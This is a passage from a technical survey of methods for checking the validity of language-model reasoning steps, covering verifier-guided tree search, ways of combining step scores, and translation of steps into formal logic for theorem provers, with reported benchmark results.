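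There is less evidence on whether models favour their own work. Kohli and colleagues cite earlier findings that they do. In the medical test, a Qwen model wrote the answers, and the most lenient verifier was another Qwen model, which rejected only 4% of the unsound segments. But that verifier was also the most lenient of the four open models on the mathematics problems, so it may simply be weak. Li and colleagues' panel showed no obvious favouritism. It accepted 74% of the well-formed deductive steps from Grok 3, which was not on the panel, but only 40% of those from o3, a panel member.

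The objection is most serious for mistakes that nearly all models make, because then a verifier from another company is no safer. Mistaking truth for validity may be one of these mistakes. In a tree with true leaves and a correct answer, an invalid step will usually contain only true sentences, the group on which GPT-4 did worst in BaRDa. If 80% of the steps in such trees are valid, filtering them with a verifier that has GPT-4's error rates in BaRDa would raise that share to only 86%. The best recent models would probably do much better, given their results on syllogisms, but high overall accuracy does not establish this, so a verifier's accuracy on invalid steps with true sentences has to be measured separately.

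Replacing a step's key terms with invented words, like those Poddar and colleagues use, could keep the truth of its statements from influencing the model's judgement. "Armour is made of metal, metal conducts heat, so armour conducts electricity" becomes "a zorp is made of blick, blick conducts fenn, so a zorp conducts tand". The missing connection is then obvious, whatever the model believes about armour. The method works only for steps that do not depend on the meanings of the replaced words. A model would wrongly reject the inference about Greg's cousin if "cousin" were replaced, because the inference depends on what that word means.

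## Using step scores to build and rank whole trees

A system that writes a tree one step at a time has to choose which steps to keep and which finished tree to show. Many systems use a verifier for both choices. They generate many candidate steps, score them and search for the tree with the best scores. This can remove a bad step before other steps depend on it. But the verifier's mistakes also affect which tree the reader sees, and a longer search gives the verifier more chances to score a step wrongly.

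### Steps that are both valid and relevant

*Generating Natural Language Proofs with Verifier-Guided Search* (Yang, Deng and Chen, 2022) describes a dilemma for systems that build trees upwards from supplied facts. If the generator, the model that writes the steps, is given the hypothesis, it tends to invent steps that lead to it whether or not they follow. Without the hypothesis, it writes many valid steps that are irrelevant to the question.

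In one example, the hypothesis is that the next new moon will occur on June 30. The premises of one step are that a new moon is a phase of the Moon and that a phase occurs 28 days after its last occurrence. EntailmentWriter concluded that the next new moon will occur 28 days after June 2. That fits the hypothesis, but neither premise mentions June.

Yang and colleagues' system, NLProofS, gives the generator the hypothesis and uses a separate verifier to catch invalid steps. From the same two premises, NLProofS concluded only that the next new moon will occur 28 days after the last one. The verifier's input is the premises and conclusion of a single step, so its score cannot reflect whether the step leads towards the hypothesis, except in the last step, where the conclusion is the hypothesis.

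To get invalid steps for training the verifier, Yang and colleagues automatically altered gold steps in three ways:

- They removed premises and kept the conclusion.
- They replaced a premise with a similar sentence from the supplied facts.
- They replaced the conclusion with a copy of one of the premises.

Replacing a premise is especially useful because it can produce an invalid step made of true sentences, the kind that GPT-4 judged least accurately in BaRDa. For example, "metals conduct electricity" can become "metals conduct heat".

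However, some of the automatic labels are wrong. If we remove "steel is a metal" from the lower step of the armour tree, the step infers that the armour is made of metal because it is made of steel. Most readers would accept that, but the training data would label it invalid. Steps that only copy a premise are also wrongly labelled invalid, and Yang and colleagues themselves call them "technically valid but not useful". The verifier is therefore trained to recognise the explicit, informative steps that EntailmentBank's annotators tried to write, which are only some of the valid steps.

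NLProofS uses the verifier in a search:

1. The generator writes a complete first tree, taking the likeliest step each time.
2. The program picks part of a tree it has already found, and the generator proposes several next steps.
3. The program scores each step by averaging the verifier's score with the probability that the generator gave the step.
4. If a step reaches a new conclusion, the program adds it. If it gives an existing conclusion a better score, it replaces the old step.
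5. When no proposal improves anything, the program returns the best tree it has found for the hypothesis.

### How much the verifier helped

In EntailmentBank's distractor setting, 33.3% of NLProofS's trees matched the gold tree perfectly, up from 27.7% for METGEN, the best earlier system. Yang and colleagues then removed parts of their system to see what had produced the gain:

| Version | Trees matching the gold tree |
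|---|---|
| Whole tree written at once | 27.1% |
| Step by step, without search | 31.8% |
| Search with the generator's scores only | 31.9% |
| Search with the verifier's scores only | 29.7% |
| Search with both | 33.3% |

Most of the gain came from writing the tree step by step. Search with both scores added 1.5 points, or about five of the 340 test trees, which is no more than the typical variation between training runs. Search with the verifier alone did worse than no search. The verifier may have accepted bad steps or led the search to valid trees that differ from the gold ones. This measure counts both as failures.

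The system does better in human evaluation. Yang and colleagues labelled 100 steps from each of three systems and judged 43% valid for EntailmentWriter, 65% for their own system without search and 77% for the full version. With samples this small, the true gain from search and verification could be anywhere from nothing to about 24 points.

The verifier mattered much more on RuleTaker, a set of artificial logic problems in which a statement may be provable, disprovable or neither. Without the verifier's scores, NLProofS's answer accuracy fell from 99.3% to 67.0%. Every hypothesis in EntailmentBank is true, so the system only has to find a good tree for each one. On RuleTaker it also has to give low scores to arguments for false statements, which a generator trained only on good steps has never learned to do. A system that chooses among four answers faces the same problem, because three of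 its hypotheses are false.

A verifier can also choose only from the steps the generator proposes. When Yang and colleagues gave every gold step among the candidates the highest possible score on the validation questions, the share of perfect trees rose by only 0.8 points. Adding the gold steps to the candidates raised the share by 29.2 points, to about 66%.

### Combining the scores of several steps

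Suppose a tree has three steps and the verifier scores each at 0.9. The product of the scores is 0.73, but the minimum is 0.9. Entailer multiplies, and includes the scores of the leaves. NLProofS gives every leaf a score of 1 and uses the minimum:

score(conclusion) = min(step score, score(*p*₁), …, score(*p*ₙ))

A tree's score is therefore the score of its weakest step.

If 0.9 is the probability that a step is valid, and errors in different steps are independent, the product is the probability that all three are valid. If the steps tend to fail together, the probability is higher, and it reaches 0.9 if they all fail in exactly the same cases. If no two ever fail together, it is 1 − 3 × 0.1 = 0.7. In general, for step scores *s*₁, …, *s*ₙ:

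1 − [(1 − *s*₁) + … + (1 − *s*ₙ)] ≤ P(all steps valid) ≤ min(*s*₁, …, *s*ₙ)

The minimum is thus the most optimistic estimate consistent with the scores, and it becomes less realistic as trees grow. For ten steps that each score 0.9, the product is 0.35, but the minimum is still 0.9.

Ranking trees by the product of their step scores can favour large leaps. Suppose one tree derives the armour's conductivity from all three leaves in a single step scored at 0.85, and another takes two smaller steps scored at 0.92 each. The second tree's product is 0.846, so it ranks just below the first. Ranking by the minimum step score puts the second tree first, and its smaller steps are easier to check and closer to EntailmentBank's rule of one inference per step.

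The minimum, however, doesn't distinguish one doubtful step from several. A tree with scores of 0.6, 0.99 and 0.99 ties with a tree that has three steps at 0.6, even though their products are 0.59 and 0.22. The minimum also tends to be lower for longer trees, since every added step is another chance of a low score. If each step independently has a 10% chance of a low score, about 27% of three-step trees will contain at least one.

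The minimum step score requires less accurate scores from the verifier than the product does, because only the order of the scores affects which tree ranks first. An overconfident verifier that still ranks steps correctly will lead to the same choice. The product needs scores that are close to real probabilities. The minimum is usually safer for comparing trees of different lengths, but it overstates the chance that the top-ranked tree has no invalid step.

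Averaging step scores is hard to defend as a test of validity. A tree with nine steps scored 1 and one scored 0 would average 0.9, even though its argument fails.

### How search finds the verifier's mistakes

Suppose a verifier wrongly accepts 10% of invalid steps, and a generator proposes ten invalid steps for the same hypothesis. If the verifier's errors are independent, the chance that it accepts at least one is

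1 − 0.9¹⁰ = 0.65

With 40 invalid candidates, the chance that the verifier accepts at least one is over 98%. A verifier that looks accurate on single steps can therefore accept an invalid step for most hypotheses. Because the search keeps the candidate with the highest score, it favours the invalid steps that the verifier overrates most.

Wrong answers benefit most from this. If all the leaves are true, a deductively valid tree cannot lead to a false hypothesis, so any tree the search finds for a wrong answer contains an invalid step. With three wrong answers and ten invalid candidates for each, the verifier has a 96% chance of accepting at least one. The system then picks the right answer only if that answer's tree scores higher.

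The verifier's errors are unlikely to be independent, since a generator often proposes the same faulty idea in different words. If the verifier treats all ten versions alike, the chance of accepting at least one falls from 65% to 10%, but the errors are concentrated on particular questions. For example, if the verifier misses half of the invalid steps on a fifth of the questions, because those steps share a fault it recognises poorly, and catches every invalid step on the rest, it still accepts 10% overall. With ten separate tries, it will almost certainly accept an invalid step on a question in the difficult fifth, and it will never accept one on the others. More searching will not help on the difficult questions, and several accepted trees with the same fault may look like independent support for the answer.

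Adding a second verifier, like using a panel of models, helps only if the verifiers make different mistakes. If two verifiers each accept 10% of invalid steps and their errors are independent, both will accept only 1% of those steps, and the chance that both accept at least one of ten invalid steps falls to about 10%. A verifier that shares the generator's errors may accept more than 10% of invalid steps.

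Experiments on mathematics problems suggest that longer searches can hurt results. *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) compares verifier-guided search with repeated sampling, in which a model writes more solutions. Guided search did better with one sample but improved more slowly as the number of samples grew. With two of the models, repeated sampling overtook one kind of guided search at four samples and was about 20% ahead at 32. Giving the verifier more candidates did not help and sometimes made the results worse.

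### Planning several steps ahead

A step can be valid and still be a poor choice if it doesn't help reach the conclusion. FAME, which Hong and colleagues built in 2023, therefore scores a step partly by what it makes possible later. It uses Monte-Carlo planning, a method also used in game-playing programs, to try out sequences of steps and record how well they turn out.

A small language model called the controller suggests the moves. It can retrieve more facts, combine chosen premises into a conclusion, or stop. For each answer option, FAME runs 30 simulations:

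1. It starts with an empty tree and follows moves it has already explored.
2. It tries one new move and scores the resulting partial tree.
3. It uses that score to update the value of every move that led there, so that a move's value reflects the best continuation found so far.

At each point, FAME follows the move *a* with the highest value of

*Q*(*a*) + 0.2 × *P*(*a*) × √*N* / (1 + *N*(*a*))

Here *Q*(*a*) is the move's value so far, *P*(*a*) is the probability the controller gives it, *N*(*a*) is the number of times FAME has tried it, and *N* is the total number of tries for all moves from that point. The second term shrinks as FAME repeats a move. The search therefore starts with moves the controller gives a high probability and shifts towards those with a high value so far.

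On 187 development questions, FAME answered 67.7% correctly with this method. With the same limit on moves, it reached 59.1% by always taking the controller's first choice, 62.0% by filtering candidates one step at a time, and 64.2% with beam search, which keeps the few best partial trees. The lead over beam search is only six or seven questions. On the test questions, FAME reached 67.1% and an Entailer model of similar size reached 53.1%, though FAME could also draw on a collection of reliable facts.

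FAME's scoring is weaker than its planning. It averages the verifier's scores for the steps, then averages the result with a score for how well the last conclusion supports the hypothesis. For a question about how long the Moon takes to go around the Earth, FAME supported the wrong answer of seven days by combining the facts that a revolution takes one month and that a week has seven days, and concluding that a revolution takes seven days. The verifier clearly rejected this step, scoring it 0.0009. But the conclusion matched the hypothesis and got a support score of 1, so the tree scored 0.50. FAME then averaged this with the controller's probability that the hypothesis was proved, 0.0084, giving the answer a final score of 0.25. Taking the minimum instead of averaging would have reduced the score almost to zero.

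The students who rated GPT-3's trees for 50 questions also rated those of FAME and two other systems:

| System | Facts true | Steps valid | Conclusion supports the answer | Tree passes all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 100% | 23.2% | 72% | 4% |
| ChatGPT | 100% | 38.3% | 52% | 14% |
| Entailer | 72.8% | 48.0% | 82% | 24% |
| FAME | 100% | 66.0% | 82% | 46% |

The raters agreed fairly well, with chance-corrected agreement between 0.70 and 0.81. They counted a step as invalid if it merely repeated a premise. Only Entailer had false facts, because it wrote its own while the other systems took theirs from a fixed collection.

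FAME's trees were clearly the best, but even with planning, about a third of their steps were invalid. GPT-3 and ChatGPT, both now old models, wrote much worse trees but answered 86% and 92% of questions correctly, so they evidently could find the answers without valid trees.

Hong and colleagues also used the verifier to choose some of FAME's training examples. After each round of training, they kept the controller's trees for correct answers if the trees scored above 0.98, and trained the controller further on them. They checked 100 of these examples and found that 61 matched the gold tree, 30 were different but valid, and 9 were invalid. This method keeps valid trees that a comparison with the gold tree would reject, but training on the invalid ones may teach the controller to choose premises that lead to errors the verifier misses.

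### TREEWISE and its filter

Weir and colleagues built a search program, TREEWISE, to test verifiers trained on their scoring guide. It works down from the hypothesis. For each statement, it retrieves passages from a collection such as Wikipedia and checks whether one of them entails the statement. If none does, a language model proposes 40 decompositions, or 80 for the hypothesis itself. Verifiers filter out those that would not support the statement, and TREEWISE then tries to prove each premise of the rest. It expands at most 80 statements.

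Weir and colleagues compared two versions that differed only in their filters. One used an older classifier and ordinary ChatGPT with worked examples. The other used a small classifier and ChatGPT, both trained on GPT-4's labels.

| Questions | Source of facts | Accuracy, old → new filter | Tree quality, old → new filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| EntailmentBank | WorldTree | 72.8% → 79.2% | 71.6 → 75.2 |
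| EntailmentBank | Wikipedia | 69.0% → 73.2% | 71.9 → 74.7 |
| HotpotQA | Wikipedia | 46.1% → 51.3% | 62.9 → 66.6 |

The first gain in accuracy amounts to about 22 of 340 questions. Gains in all three settings make chance a less likely explanation. But the new filter did not help every system. When Weir and colleagues used the trained ChatGPT to choose among finished trees from a simpler step-by-step generator, accuracy on HotpotQA fell from 49.4% to 47.5%.

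Even with the better filter, TREEWISE finds trees for wrong answers. *From Models to Microtheories* (Weir, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues, 2024) tested it on another set of science questions, with Wikipedia as the source of facts. TREEWISE found a tree for 84% of the correct answers but chose the correct answer only 69.2% of the time. It picks the answer with the highest-scoring tree, so if the two figures come from the same searches, a wrong answer must have had a better-scoring tree on at least about 15% of the questions. Adding thousands of facts written by GPT-4 raised the figures to 92% and 78%, but missing facts do not explain the gap, since it barely changed.

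### GPT-4 as teacher and judge

To measure tree quality, Weir and colleagues had GPT-4 score each step with the RDTE scoring guide and used the lowest step score as the tree's score. But GPT-4 had also supplied the labels that trained the new filter. If GPT-4 consistently scores some kind of invalid step too highly, the filter will learn to accept it, and GPT-4 will then give the resulting trees high scores. The rise from 71.6 to 75.2 therefore shows that the trees came closer to meeting GPT-4's standard. GPT-4's scores only partly agreed with human scores, with a rank correlation of 0.61 for science questions and 0.44 for HotpotQA.

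Two other results do not depend on GPT-4's evaluation of the trees. One comes from testing on RDTE's human labels. On science arguments, the new classifier's precision was about twice that of the classifier it replaced, and training raised ChatGPT's precision from 31% to 46%. A smaller share of the steps that the new filters accepted were therefore bad, at least by the standard of RDTE's annotators.

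The other is the rise in accuracy, which Weir and colleagues measured against known correct answers. This is good evidence that the filter made TREEWISE better at answering questions, but weaker evidence that it made the steps valid more often. The scoring guide penalises false premises as well as bad inferences, so the filter may have raised accuracy by learning to reject arguments for wrong answers because they contain false statements, without getting any better at recognising whether a conclusion follows from its premises.

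Because of this circularity, the tree-quality score is an unreliable measure of how much the trees improved, though they may still have improved. The best check would be to have people rate trees from both versions without knowing which filter produced them. A different model could judge the trees instead if its scores were first compared with human ones, though it might share some of GPT-4's mistakes.

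### Systems since 2025

Sanders and Van Durme (2025), in *Bonsai*, also split a hypothesis into smaller claims, but their system puts its effort into estimating how likely each leaf is. A language model starts from a rough probability and adjusts it as it reads each piece of evidence. To combine two claims *A* and *B*, the system uses the evidence *O* as follows:

P(*A* and *B* | *O*) = P(*A* | *B*, *O*) × P(*B* | *O*)

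Estimating *A* on the assumption that *B* is true avoids treating related claims as independent. Suppose "the armour is made of steel" has a probability of 0.90 and "the armour is made of metal" has a probability of 0.92. If the armour is made of steel, it is certainly made of metal, so the probability that both are true is 0.90. Multiplying the two probabilities as if the claims were independent gives 0.83.

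The formula assumes that the hypothesis is true exactly when both claims are. This works for "the hurricane affected Barbuda, Cuba and Haiti", which Bonsai can split into separate claims about each place. It does not work for the armour's conductivity, because both premises could be true while leather straps kept the plates apart. Bonsai does not score the step from premises to conclusion, so it would miss this possibility. Sanders and Van Durme acknowledge that their system gives up TREEWISE's systematic proof of entailment.

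The Bonsai paper also found that multiplying leaf scores penalises answers with more leaves, while averaging them is too forgiving of a very unlikely leaf. On EntailmentBank questions, where the answers have similar numbers of leaves, Bonsai multiplied the scores and got 87.7% right, compared with the 79.2% that Weir and colleagues reported for TREEWISE. Bonsai uses the stronger GPT-4o, which probably accounts for some of the difference. When GPT-4o itself chose the answer after reading the leaves and their scores, accuracy rose to 95.6%, close to the 96.0% it gets on similar questions without a tree. This makes it hard to tell whether GPT-4o relied on the tree or would have chosen the same answer without it.

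*Probabilistic Soundness Guarantees in LLM Reasoning Chains* (2025) deals with errors that spread from one step to the next. If a system wrongly concludes that armour is made of wood, a later step may follow from that conclusion and get a high score. The paper's method goes through the reasoning in order and keeps a conclusion as a premise for later steps only if the claims already kept entail it. It would drop the claim about wood, and anything that depended on that claim would lose its support. A model still has to judge entailment, so a bad step that it accepts can support others.

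In formal mathematics, a search can use a checker that does not make this kind of mistake. *VERITAS* (2026) describes a system that writes proofs in Lean, a language whose software checks every step. In one example, five attempts at a proof failed at the same point. Lean had accepted the steps before that point and reported what remained to be proved, so the system continued from there and completed the proof. Because Lean rejects every invalid step, generating more candidates can only improve the chance of finding a valid proof.

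## Translating steps into logic and proving them

Lean rejects every invalid step, but it works on formulas, and entailment trees are written in English. To use a checker like Lean on a tree, researchers have a language model translate each sentence into logic. A proof can then show whether the conclusion's formula follows from the premises' formulas, but not whether the formulas mean the same as the sentences. Recent measurements show that translations often go wrong.

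### Proving one step

In first-order logic, ∃ means "there is", ∀ means "for all", ∧ means "and", → means "if … then" and ¬ means "not". With *a* for the suit of armour, the formulas for the lower step of the armour tree are:

- First premise: ∃*y* (Made(*a*, *y*) ∧ Steel(*y*))
- Second premise: ∀*y* (Steel(*y*) → Metal(*y*))
- Conclusion: ∃*y* (Made(*a*, *y*) ∧ Metal(*y*))

A theorem prover typically assumes the premises and the opposite of the conclusion, then looks for a contradiction:

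1. By the first premise, the armour is made of something that is steel. Call it *c*, so Made(*a*, *c*) and Steel(*c*).
2. By the second premise, Metal(*c*).
3. The opposite of the conclusion is that the armour is made of nothing that is metal, so ¬Metal(*c*).
4. Metal(*c*) and ¬Metal(*c*) contradict each other, so the conclusion has to be true whenever the premises are.

The upper step infers Conducts(*a*) from the premises that the armour is made of metal and that metals conduct electricity. This time there is no contradiction, and a solver can instead produce a countermodel, a possible case in which the premises are true and the conclusion is false. One countermodel has two objects, the armour *a* and a metal plate *c*. The armour is made of *c*, and *c* conducts electricity, but *a* does not.

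A search can also end with neither a proof nor a countermodel. No program can settle every question in first-order logic, so provers stop at a time limit. That leaves three possible results:

| Result | What the program found | What this shows about the formulas |
|---|---|---|
| Proved | A proof | The conclusion follows |
| Shown not to follow | A countermodel | The conclusion does not follow |
| Not proved | Neither | Nothing |

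A conclusion that does not follow from the premises may still be true. To show that the premises make it false, the program would have to prove its negation. Several of the systems described below search only for proofs, so when they find none, they cannot determine whether the step does not follow or they missed its proof.

### When the names do not match

*Natural Language to First-Order Logic LLM-based Autoformalization* (2026) defines autoformalisation as producing a formula and its vocabulary, which can include an ordinary-language label for each symbol's meaning. In the most common version of the task, the translator outputs only the formula, and the reader has to work out what the symbols mean from context.

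A prover has no access to the meanings of the words in predicate names. Suppose a language model translates "a suit of armour is made of steel" as MadeOfSteel(*a*), "steel is a metal" as ∀*y* (Steel(*y*) → Metal(*y*)), and "a suit of armour is made of metal" as MadeOfMetal(*a*). Each formula is reasonable by itself, but none connects MadeOfSteel with Steel, so a solver will find a countermodel and a good step will look invalid.

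*Entailment-Preserving First-order Logic Representations in Natural Language Entailment* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example about volcanic eruptions in which one formula uses the name "ash" and another uses "ashCloud". The formulas also treat blocking in one place as a property of a single thing and in another as a relation between two things. Either mismatch is enough to prevent a proof.

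The pipeline that Feng and Hunter built for arguments with missing premises handles mismatches by treating similar expressions as the same. For example, it matches "tiger walk" with "tiger move" because their similarity of 0.85 is above a threshold of 0.6, so it can infer that a tiger is moving from the fact that it is walking. But similarity has no direction, so the same score would also support inferring that a tiger is walking from the fact that it is moving. "Conducts heat" and "conducts electricity" might also be similar enough to match, which would give the faulty version of the armour step a proof.

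### How often translation preserves a step

Lee and colleagues measured how often a translator produces formulas that a prover can use. They split EntailmentBank's trees into single steps, translated every sentence into a formula, and checked whether the prover Vampire could derive each conclusion from its premises. The *entailment-preserving rate* is the share of steps for which Vampire succeeds. The formulas may use any names, as long as the names are consistent.

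Contradictory premises entail any conclusion, so the researchers excluded proofs that might depend on a contradiction. They counted a proof only if it used every premise and the conclusion introduced no new names.

The results cover 408 test steps. For the last column, the translator produced 16 versions of each sentence, and a step counted as a success if any combination of versions gave a proof.

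| Translator | One version | 16 versions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2.9% | 13.2% |
| T5, trained only on sentence translation | 5.6% | 15.4% |
| T5, also trained on steps | 7.4% | 32.8% |

The T5 model has 220 million parameters, which is very small by current standards. To train it on steps, Lee and colleagues had it translate each sentence several ways, counted how many successful combinations included each translation, and rewarded the translations with the highest counts. After this training, the model used fewer names for the same idea.

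Translation errors explain only part of the low rates. EntailmentBank's steps only have to meet the looser standard of textual entailment, so many of them should have no proof even when translated accurately. When Valentino and colleagues translated WorldTree explanations by hand, they found only 39% valid. Still, 7.4% is so far below 39% that translation must account for much of the failure.

The higher rates with 16 versions may be partly misleading. A step with two premises and a conclusion has 16³ = 4,096 combinations of translations, and one of them may give a proof because it misrepresents a sentence. The test contains no invalid steps, so it cannot detect this, and a translator that made everything provable would score 100%.

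Training on steps seems to encourage the translator to add content. It raised the success rate with 16 versions for all six of EntailmentBank's inference types, including three that Lee and colleagues call inductive. In one of their inductive examples, "hunting is a kind of method for obtaining food" and "animals require food for survival" lead to "some animals must hunt to survive". This does not strictly follow, since animals might get all their food in other ways, so a literal translation should not have a proof. Some of the new proofs therefore probably depend on content that the translator added.

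In an e-SNLI example, the trained model introduced the relation "has", which was not in the original sentence. Lee and colleagues see this as a promising way to capture unstated common sense. But it is a drawback for someone checking a step, because the translator has added a missing premise where the reader will not see it.

### Using failed proofs to revise an explanation

If a proof fails because the explanation has a gap, a language model can add the missing sentence. Explanation-Refiner, a system from 2024, repeats this until a prover finds a proof. Quan, Valentino and colleagues (2025), in *Faithful and Robust LLM-Driven Theorem Proving for NLI Explanations*, describe an improved version:

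1. A language model works out the grammar of each sentence and translates it into formulas for Isabelle, a proof assistant.
2. The model corrects any syntax errors that Isabelle reports. The system also tries to prove "false" from the premises. If it succeeds, the premises contradict each other and the model has to revise them.
3. Automatic provers search for a proof.
4. If they find none, the model writes an outline of a proof, and the provers attempt each part of it. This shows where the argument breaks down.
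5. The model revises the explanation at that point, and the process starts again, for up to ten rounds.

When the provers succeed, the system drops any sentence of the explanation that the proof did not use.

In one e-SNLI example, the premise is that a man and a woman are sitting on a park bench, and the hypothesis is that there are people outside. The explanation adds that the man and woman are at the park. The provers cannot derive the hypothesis because the formulas don't state that men and women are people or that the park is outside. The model can use the failed proof to identify which facts to add.

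The table below shows the share of explanations with a proof before and after revision, from samples of 100 per dataset:

| Dataset | Model | Explanation-Refiner | 2025 version |
|---|---|---|---|
| e-SNLI | GPT-4o | 31% → 71% | 39% → 89% |
| e-SNLI | GPT-4o-mini | 13% → 30% | 32% → 77% |
| QASC | GPT-4o | 4% → 26% | 10% → 79% |
| WorldTree | GPT-4o | 2% → 13% | 9% → 56% |

On e-SNLI, the newer system raised the final rate from 71% to 89% with GPT-4o and from 30% to 77% with GPT-4o-mini. The best model, DeepSeek-V3, reached 95% on e-SNLI, 90% on QASC and 73% on WorldTree.

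Detailed feedback accounts for much of the improvement. When Quan and colleagues told GPT-4o only that the proof had failed, not where, its final rate on WorldTree fell from 56% to 17%.

The starting rates suggest that the system misses many valid arguments. With GPT-4o, it proved 39% of the original explanations from e-SNLI, 10% from QASC and 9% from WorldTree, while Valentino and colleagues' annotators had judged 63%, 25% and 39% valid, respectively. The two studies used different samples, and the annotators could interpret sentences charitably, but the difference on WorldTree is large. Some revisions may therefore have fixed the translation of an explanation that was already valid.

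A successful proof can also hide a translation error. Quan and colleagues included a check for overly broad quantifiers, such as one that makes a sentence say that *all* animals are mammals. Removing the check changed the final success rates of GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 by at most seven points, and sometimes raised them. But without it, people found quantifier errors in 10% to 38% of the translations, depending on the model and dataset. The provers could not detect these errors, since "all" usually makes a conclusion easier to prove.

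The check has the model compare the quantifiers with what is true in the world, but an accurate translation has to match the sentence. If an explanation claimed that all animals are mammals, a translator that weakened the claim would hide the mistake.

### Does a revised explanation still describe the system?

When the method revises a tree that a system used, the revised tree can misrepresent how the system reached its answer. This problem did not arise in these tests because the explanations came from datasets.

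An added premise can make a step valid even though the system never used that premise. Revising the tree this way also means searching for an argument that proves a fixed answer, so the revised tree is post hoc even if the original was not.

Deleting a fact that the final proof does not need can also mislead readers, because the system may have relied on it. The argument becomes tidier, but readers lose evidence of how the system reasoned.

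A revised tree could be faithful if the system used the revision process to choose its answer, for example by revising a tree for every option and picking the option with a proof. But the system would need a separate way to check whether the added premises are true, because the provers accept false ones. Otherwise, a model could prove that a wooden spoon conducts electricity by adding the premise that wood does.

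If the system has already used a tree to decide its answer, it is safest to keep the original tree and present the revised version as a separate argument, with the added premises marked. Readers can then see what the system relied on and what a valid argument would require.

### Inferring the premises that each step needs

VeriCoT (Feng, Weir and colleagues, 2025), a method for chains of thought, keeps the model's reasoning as written and lists the premises that would make it valid. It translates the steps into logic in order and uses a solver to check each one against the steps and premises it has already accepted. If a step follows from them, VeriCoT accepts it. If it neither follows from nor contradicts them, a language model looks for supporting premises in the question, any supplied documents or common sense. VeriCoT translates these premises too and tests the step again.

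A step that fails gets one of three labels:

- *Contradiction*: the accepted statements prove that the step is false.
- *Ungrounded*: VeriCoT found no suitable premises from which the step follows.
- *Untranslatable*: VeriCoT could not express the step in its logical language.

In the paper's main example, Charlie was born in 2005, and a step in the reasoning is that Charlie is at most 18 in 2023. This does not follow from the year of birth alone, so VeriCoT adds a general premise:

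∀*x* ∀*y* (age(*x*, *y*) ≤ *y* − birthYear(*x*))

In words, a person's age in any year is at most that year minus their birth year. The step now follows, because 2023 − 2005 = 18.

Feng and colleagues write that if the step had been "Charlie is at most 15", the new premise would contradict it. This is a mistake, because the premise sets only a maximum age and a 14-year-old Charlie would satisfy both formulas. The right label is "ungrounded", since the formulas neither prove nor disprove the claim. To get a contradiction, VeriCoT would also need a premise about the minimum age.

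Feng and colleagues ran VeriCoT with Claude 3.5 Sonnet on three sets of questions. A chain of reasoning passed if VeriCoT could support every step.

| Questions | Chains that passed | Passed without inferred premises | Correct answers among those that passed | Correct answers overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofWriter (logic problems) | 45.2% | 3.3% | 94.1% | 75.8% |
| BioASQ (biomedicine) | 25.3% | 2.9% | 84.3% | 81.4% |
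| SARA (tax law) | 15.2% | 0.6% | 87.0% | 80.0% |

A chain that passes VeriCoT is more likely to have a correct answer, though only slightly in biomedicine. Feng and colleagues call the share of passing chains with correct answers the method's precision, but it doesn't measure whether the steps are valid. Most chains that failed also had correct answers (about 61% on ProofWriter and 80% on the other two sets), so failing is poor evidence that an answer is wrong.

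Nearly all the chains that passed needed inferred premises, so the result depends on the quality of those premises, which the solver cannot check. For example, a model might propose that whatever conducts heat conducts electricity, which would allow a proof of the faulty armour step. VeriCoT can use a language model to filter out such premises. That model rated 84% to 93% of the common-sense premises acceptable, but only 77% to 81% necessary. The method's main benefit for readers is that it states these assumptions in ordinary language, so readers can reject any they disagree with.

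Feng and colleagues also returned the failed checks to the model and let it rewrite its reasoning. On ProofWriter, the share of chains that passed rose from 45.2% to 60.1%, but accuracy fell from 75.8% to 74.1%. On the other two datasets, the pass rate rose by 8 and 10 points and accuracy by less than 1.5 points. Rewriting made more of the reasoning provable but barely changed accuracy, which is a reason to doubt that the revised reasoning shows how the model chose its answer.

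### Proving the steps that can be proved

If a system translates a whole problem at once, one bad formula can ruin the entire proof. Canoğlu and Qara (2026), in *Prove What You Can*, avoid this by checking each step separately:

1. A language model writes a tree of steps and gives a verdict on the hypothesis: true, false or uncertain.
2. The system translates each step by itself and has a prover try to derive its conclusion. It keeps the steps that the prover can prove. It leaves out the others but does not count them against the model.
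3. If the verdict was "uncertain", the prover tries to derive the hypothesis, and then its negation, from the original premises and the proved steps. Otherwise the model's verdict stands.

Averaged over five recent models, this hybrid method answered 88.4% of questions correctly on FOLIO, a set of logic problems written by experts, and 78.8% on ProverQA, which has longer chains of reasoning. The best competing method scored 83.1% and 73.9%. On the easier ProofWriter, translating the whole problem scored 97.2% and the hybrid method scored 96.8%.

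The prover changed 378 uncertain verdicts across the four test sets, and 326 of the new verdicts were correct. Of the 52 wrong ones, 41 came from contradictory formulas. For example, a translator might miss that "either … or" rules out both options being true.

The prover proved 93% of the steps on the three harder sets. This is much higher than the rates on EntailmentBank, mainly because these problems state the rules that each step needs. The models were also much newer. The prover rejected only 2.8% of the steps that applied a single "if … then" rule, but 21.5% to 28.7% of those that combined several inferences or reworded a sentence. Steps in entailment trees often reword their premises, so the prover would probably reject a larger share of them.

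Proofs often fail because of the translation, so Canoğlu and Qara are right not to treat an unproved step as invalid. But their rule also protects steps that are invalid. A model that confidently answers "true" keeps its answer even if the prover cannot prove any of its steps. This makes the method better at improving answers than at finding faults in a tree.

The models' original verdicts were correct more often when the prover had proved every step than when it had proved only some. The difference was largest on ProofWriter (91.3% versus 65.5% correct) and smaller on FOLIO (87.4% versus 78.5%) and ProverQA (65.3% versus 57.1%).

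Canoğlu and Qara do not assume that the proved steps faithfully describe the model's reasoning. Their results support this caution, because most of the accuracy gain remained when the prover used only the original premises. The tree's own steps were therefore not needed for many of the changed answers.

Decompose-and-Formalise, a related system from 2026, builds an entailment tree, checks it from the bottom up and rewrites only the steps that fail. This shows more precisely where a tree needs repair, but it raises the same question of whether the revised tree still describes the system's reasoning.

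### Translators that hide mistakes

A proof can help find invalid steps only if they stay invalid after translation. *FaithformBench* (Cornish, Ghinassi and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 12,784 steps from correct solutions to mathematics problems. A language model altered each step slightly to make it invalid, and three other models judged that this had worked 97.8% of the time. Eight systems then translated the original and altered steps into Lean, and a prover tried to prove or refute each translation.

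The researchers looked for two kinds of translation error: *error induction*, where translation turns a valid step into a false formula, and *silent correction*, where it turns an invalid step into a true one. In one case of silent correction, the researchers had made a step invalid by changing a 45 to 51. The step begins with 3ˣ = 5, and the translator declared *x* to be a natural number. No natural number satisfies this equation, so the premise is always false and any conclusion follows from it, including the wrong one. When the same system translated the original step, it correctly declared *x* to be a real number.

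Cornish and colleagues combine the errors into a lower bound on how often a translator is inaccurate:

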